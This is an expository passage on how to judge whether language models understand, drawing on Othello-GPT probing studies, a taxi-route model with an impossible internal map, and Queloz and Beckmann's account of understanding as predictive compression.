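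For facts about a changing world, the best-known evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They gave it neither the board nor the rules. A single move can turn over many discs, so the list doesn't directly show who holds which square. The model still produced legal moves in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training, which excluded about a quarter of the possible games.

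They then trained a second network to work out the state of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Another team found that the model recorded discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, which made the board much easier to read. When researchers changed the internal record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board, which a table of stored games would not do.

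The Othello result doesn't show that a model can keep track of a world as open-ended as ours, because the board has only 64 squares with three possible states each. Researchers still dispute how reliably some of their tools identify a model's concepts. Towards the end of a game, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board, possibly because simple rules of thumb are then enough. Beckmann and Queloz infer that shortcuts and more sophisticated mechanisms coexist in the same model. An examiner who finds a good mechanism therefore still doesn't know how often the model uses it, but can use a random sample of questions to estimate how often its answers are right.

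A model's answers can also reveal an internal flaw. Chen and colleagues describe a model trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although its internal map of the city contained impossible streets. The researchers discovered this from sequences of the model's predictions. An examiner might have found the same flaw by asking about detours, which fits Leyton-Brown and Shoham's view that any difference worth caring about shows up in behaviour. But the examiner has to think of such questions, and evidence from inside a model can suggest them.

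Knowing how an agent works can bias the examiner against it. Turing observed in 1948 that people are less inclined to see intelligence in something once they can explain and predict its behaviour. Rapaport points out that nobody inspects a person's neurons before judging that person intelligent.

### Why people ask about understanding at all

Queloz and Beckmann start from what the concept of understanding is for. People constantly have to decide whom to trust and learn from, usually without a long record of the other person's work. A patient can't watch a doctor treat hundreds of similar cases, but can ask what causes the symptoms and what would happen without treatment. Queloz and Beckmann argue that people probe for understanding this way because understanding predicts robust competence, the ability to succeed in varied and unfamiliar situations.

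In their account, to understand a subject is to have a mental model of how its parts are connected, which makes it possible to predict new cases. A model that predicts well also shortens the description of the facts, because nobody needs to store what they can work out. If L is length in bits, M the model and D the data, the model compresses the data when

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

L(D|M) is the length of whatever still has to be stored once the model is available. For example, storing the answers to a million sums of two six-digit numbers takes 21 million bits, at 21 bits per answer. An addition program might take 1,000 bits and leave nothing else to store. If the program got 1% of the sums wrong, a list of corrections would add only about 410,000 bits.

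Compression alone isn't understanding. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets over two decades. Copying his records in shorthand would shorten them but wouldn't help anyone predict where Venus will be next month. Johannes Kepler's three laws shorten the records and also predict the position of Venus, because they describe how the planets move.

For this reason, Queloz and Beckmann hold that understanding can't be inferred from predictive success alone. Two agents may have the same record so far, one because it has grasped the structure of the subject and the other because it relies on superficial regularities that will fail in new cases. This contradicts the stronger claim. But a scope can include most of the signs they recommend looking for, such as explanations, predictions, hard cases and hypothetical questions, so their account fits well with the weaker claim,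 that a well-designed test provides good evidence of understanding.

They say these signs work because people, at least, struggle to produce all of them consistently without a suitable mental model. It is uncertain whether this is also true of language models, for the same reasons that a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a student.

Examiners also have less need for a proxy when the agent is a language model and the scope is fixed. Nobody choosing a doctor can first watch them treat 6,000 patients, but an examiner can put 6,000 questions to a model and, if the marking is affordable, measure its competence over the scope directly. Probing for understanding is more useful for predicting how the model will cope with situations outside that scope.

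Even then, looking for a clear explanation may be a mistake. Queloz and Beckmann expect systems trained mainly for accurate prediction to develop "opaque understanding", with internal models that predict well but are too complicated to communicate. An examiner who weights explanations heavily could fail such a system and pass a less reliable one that gives clear explanations.
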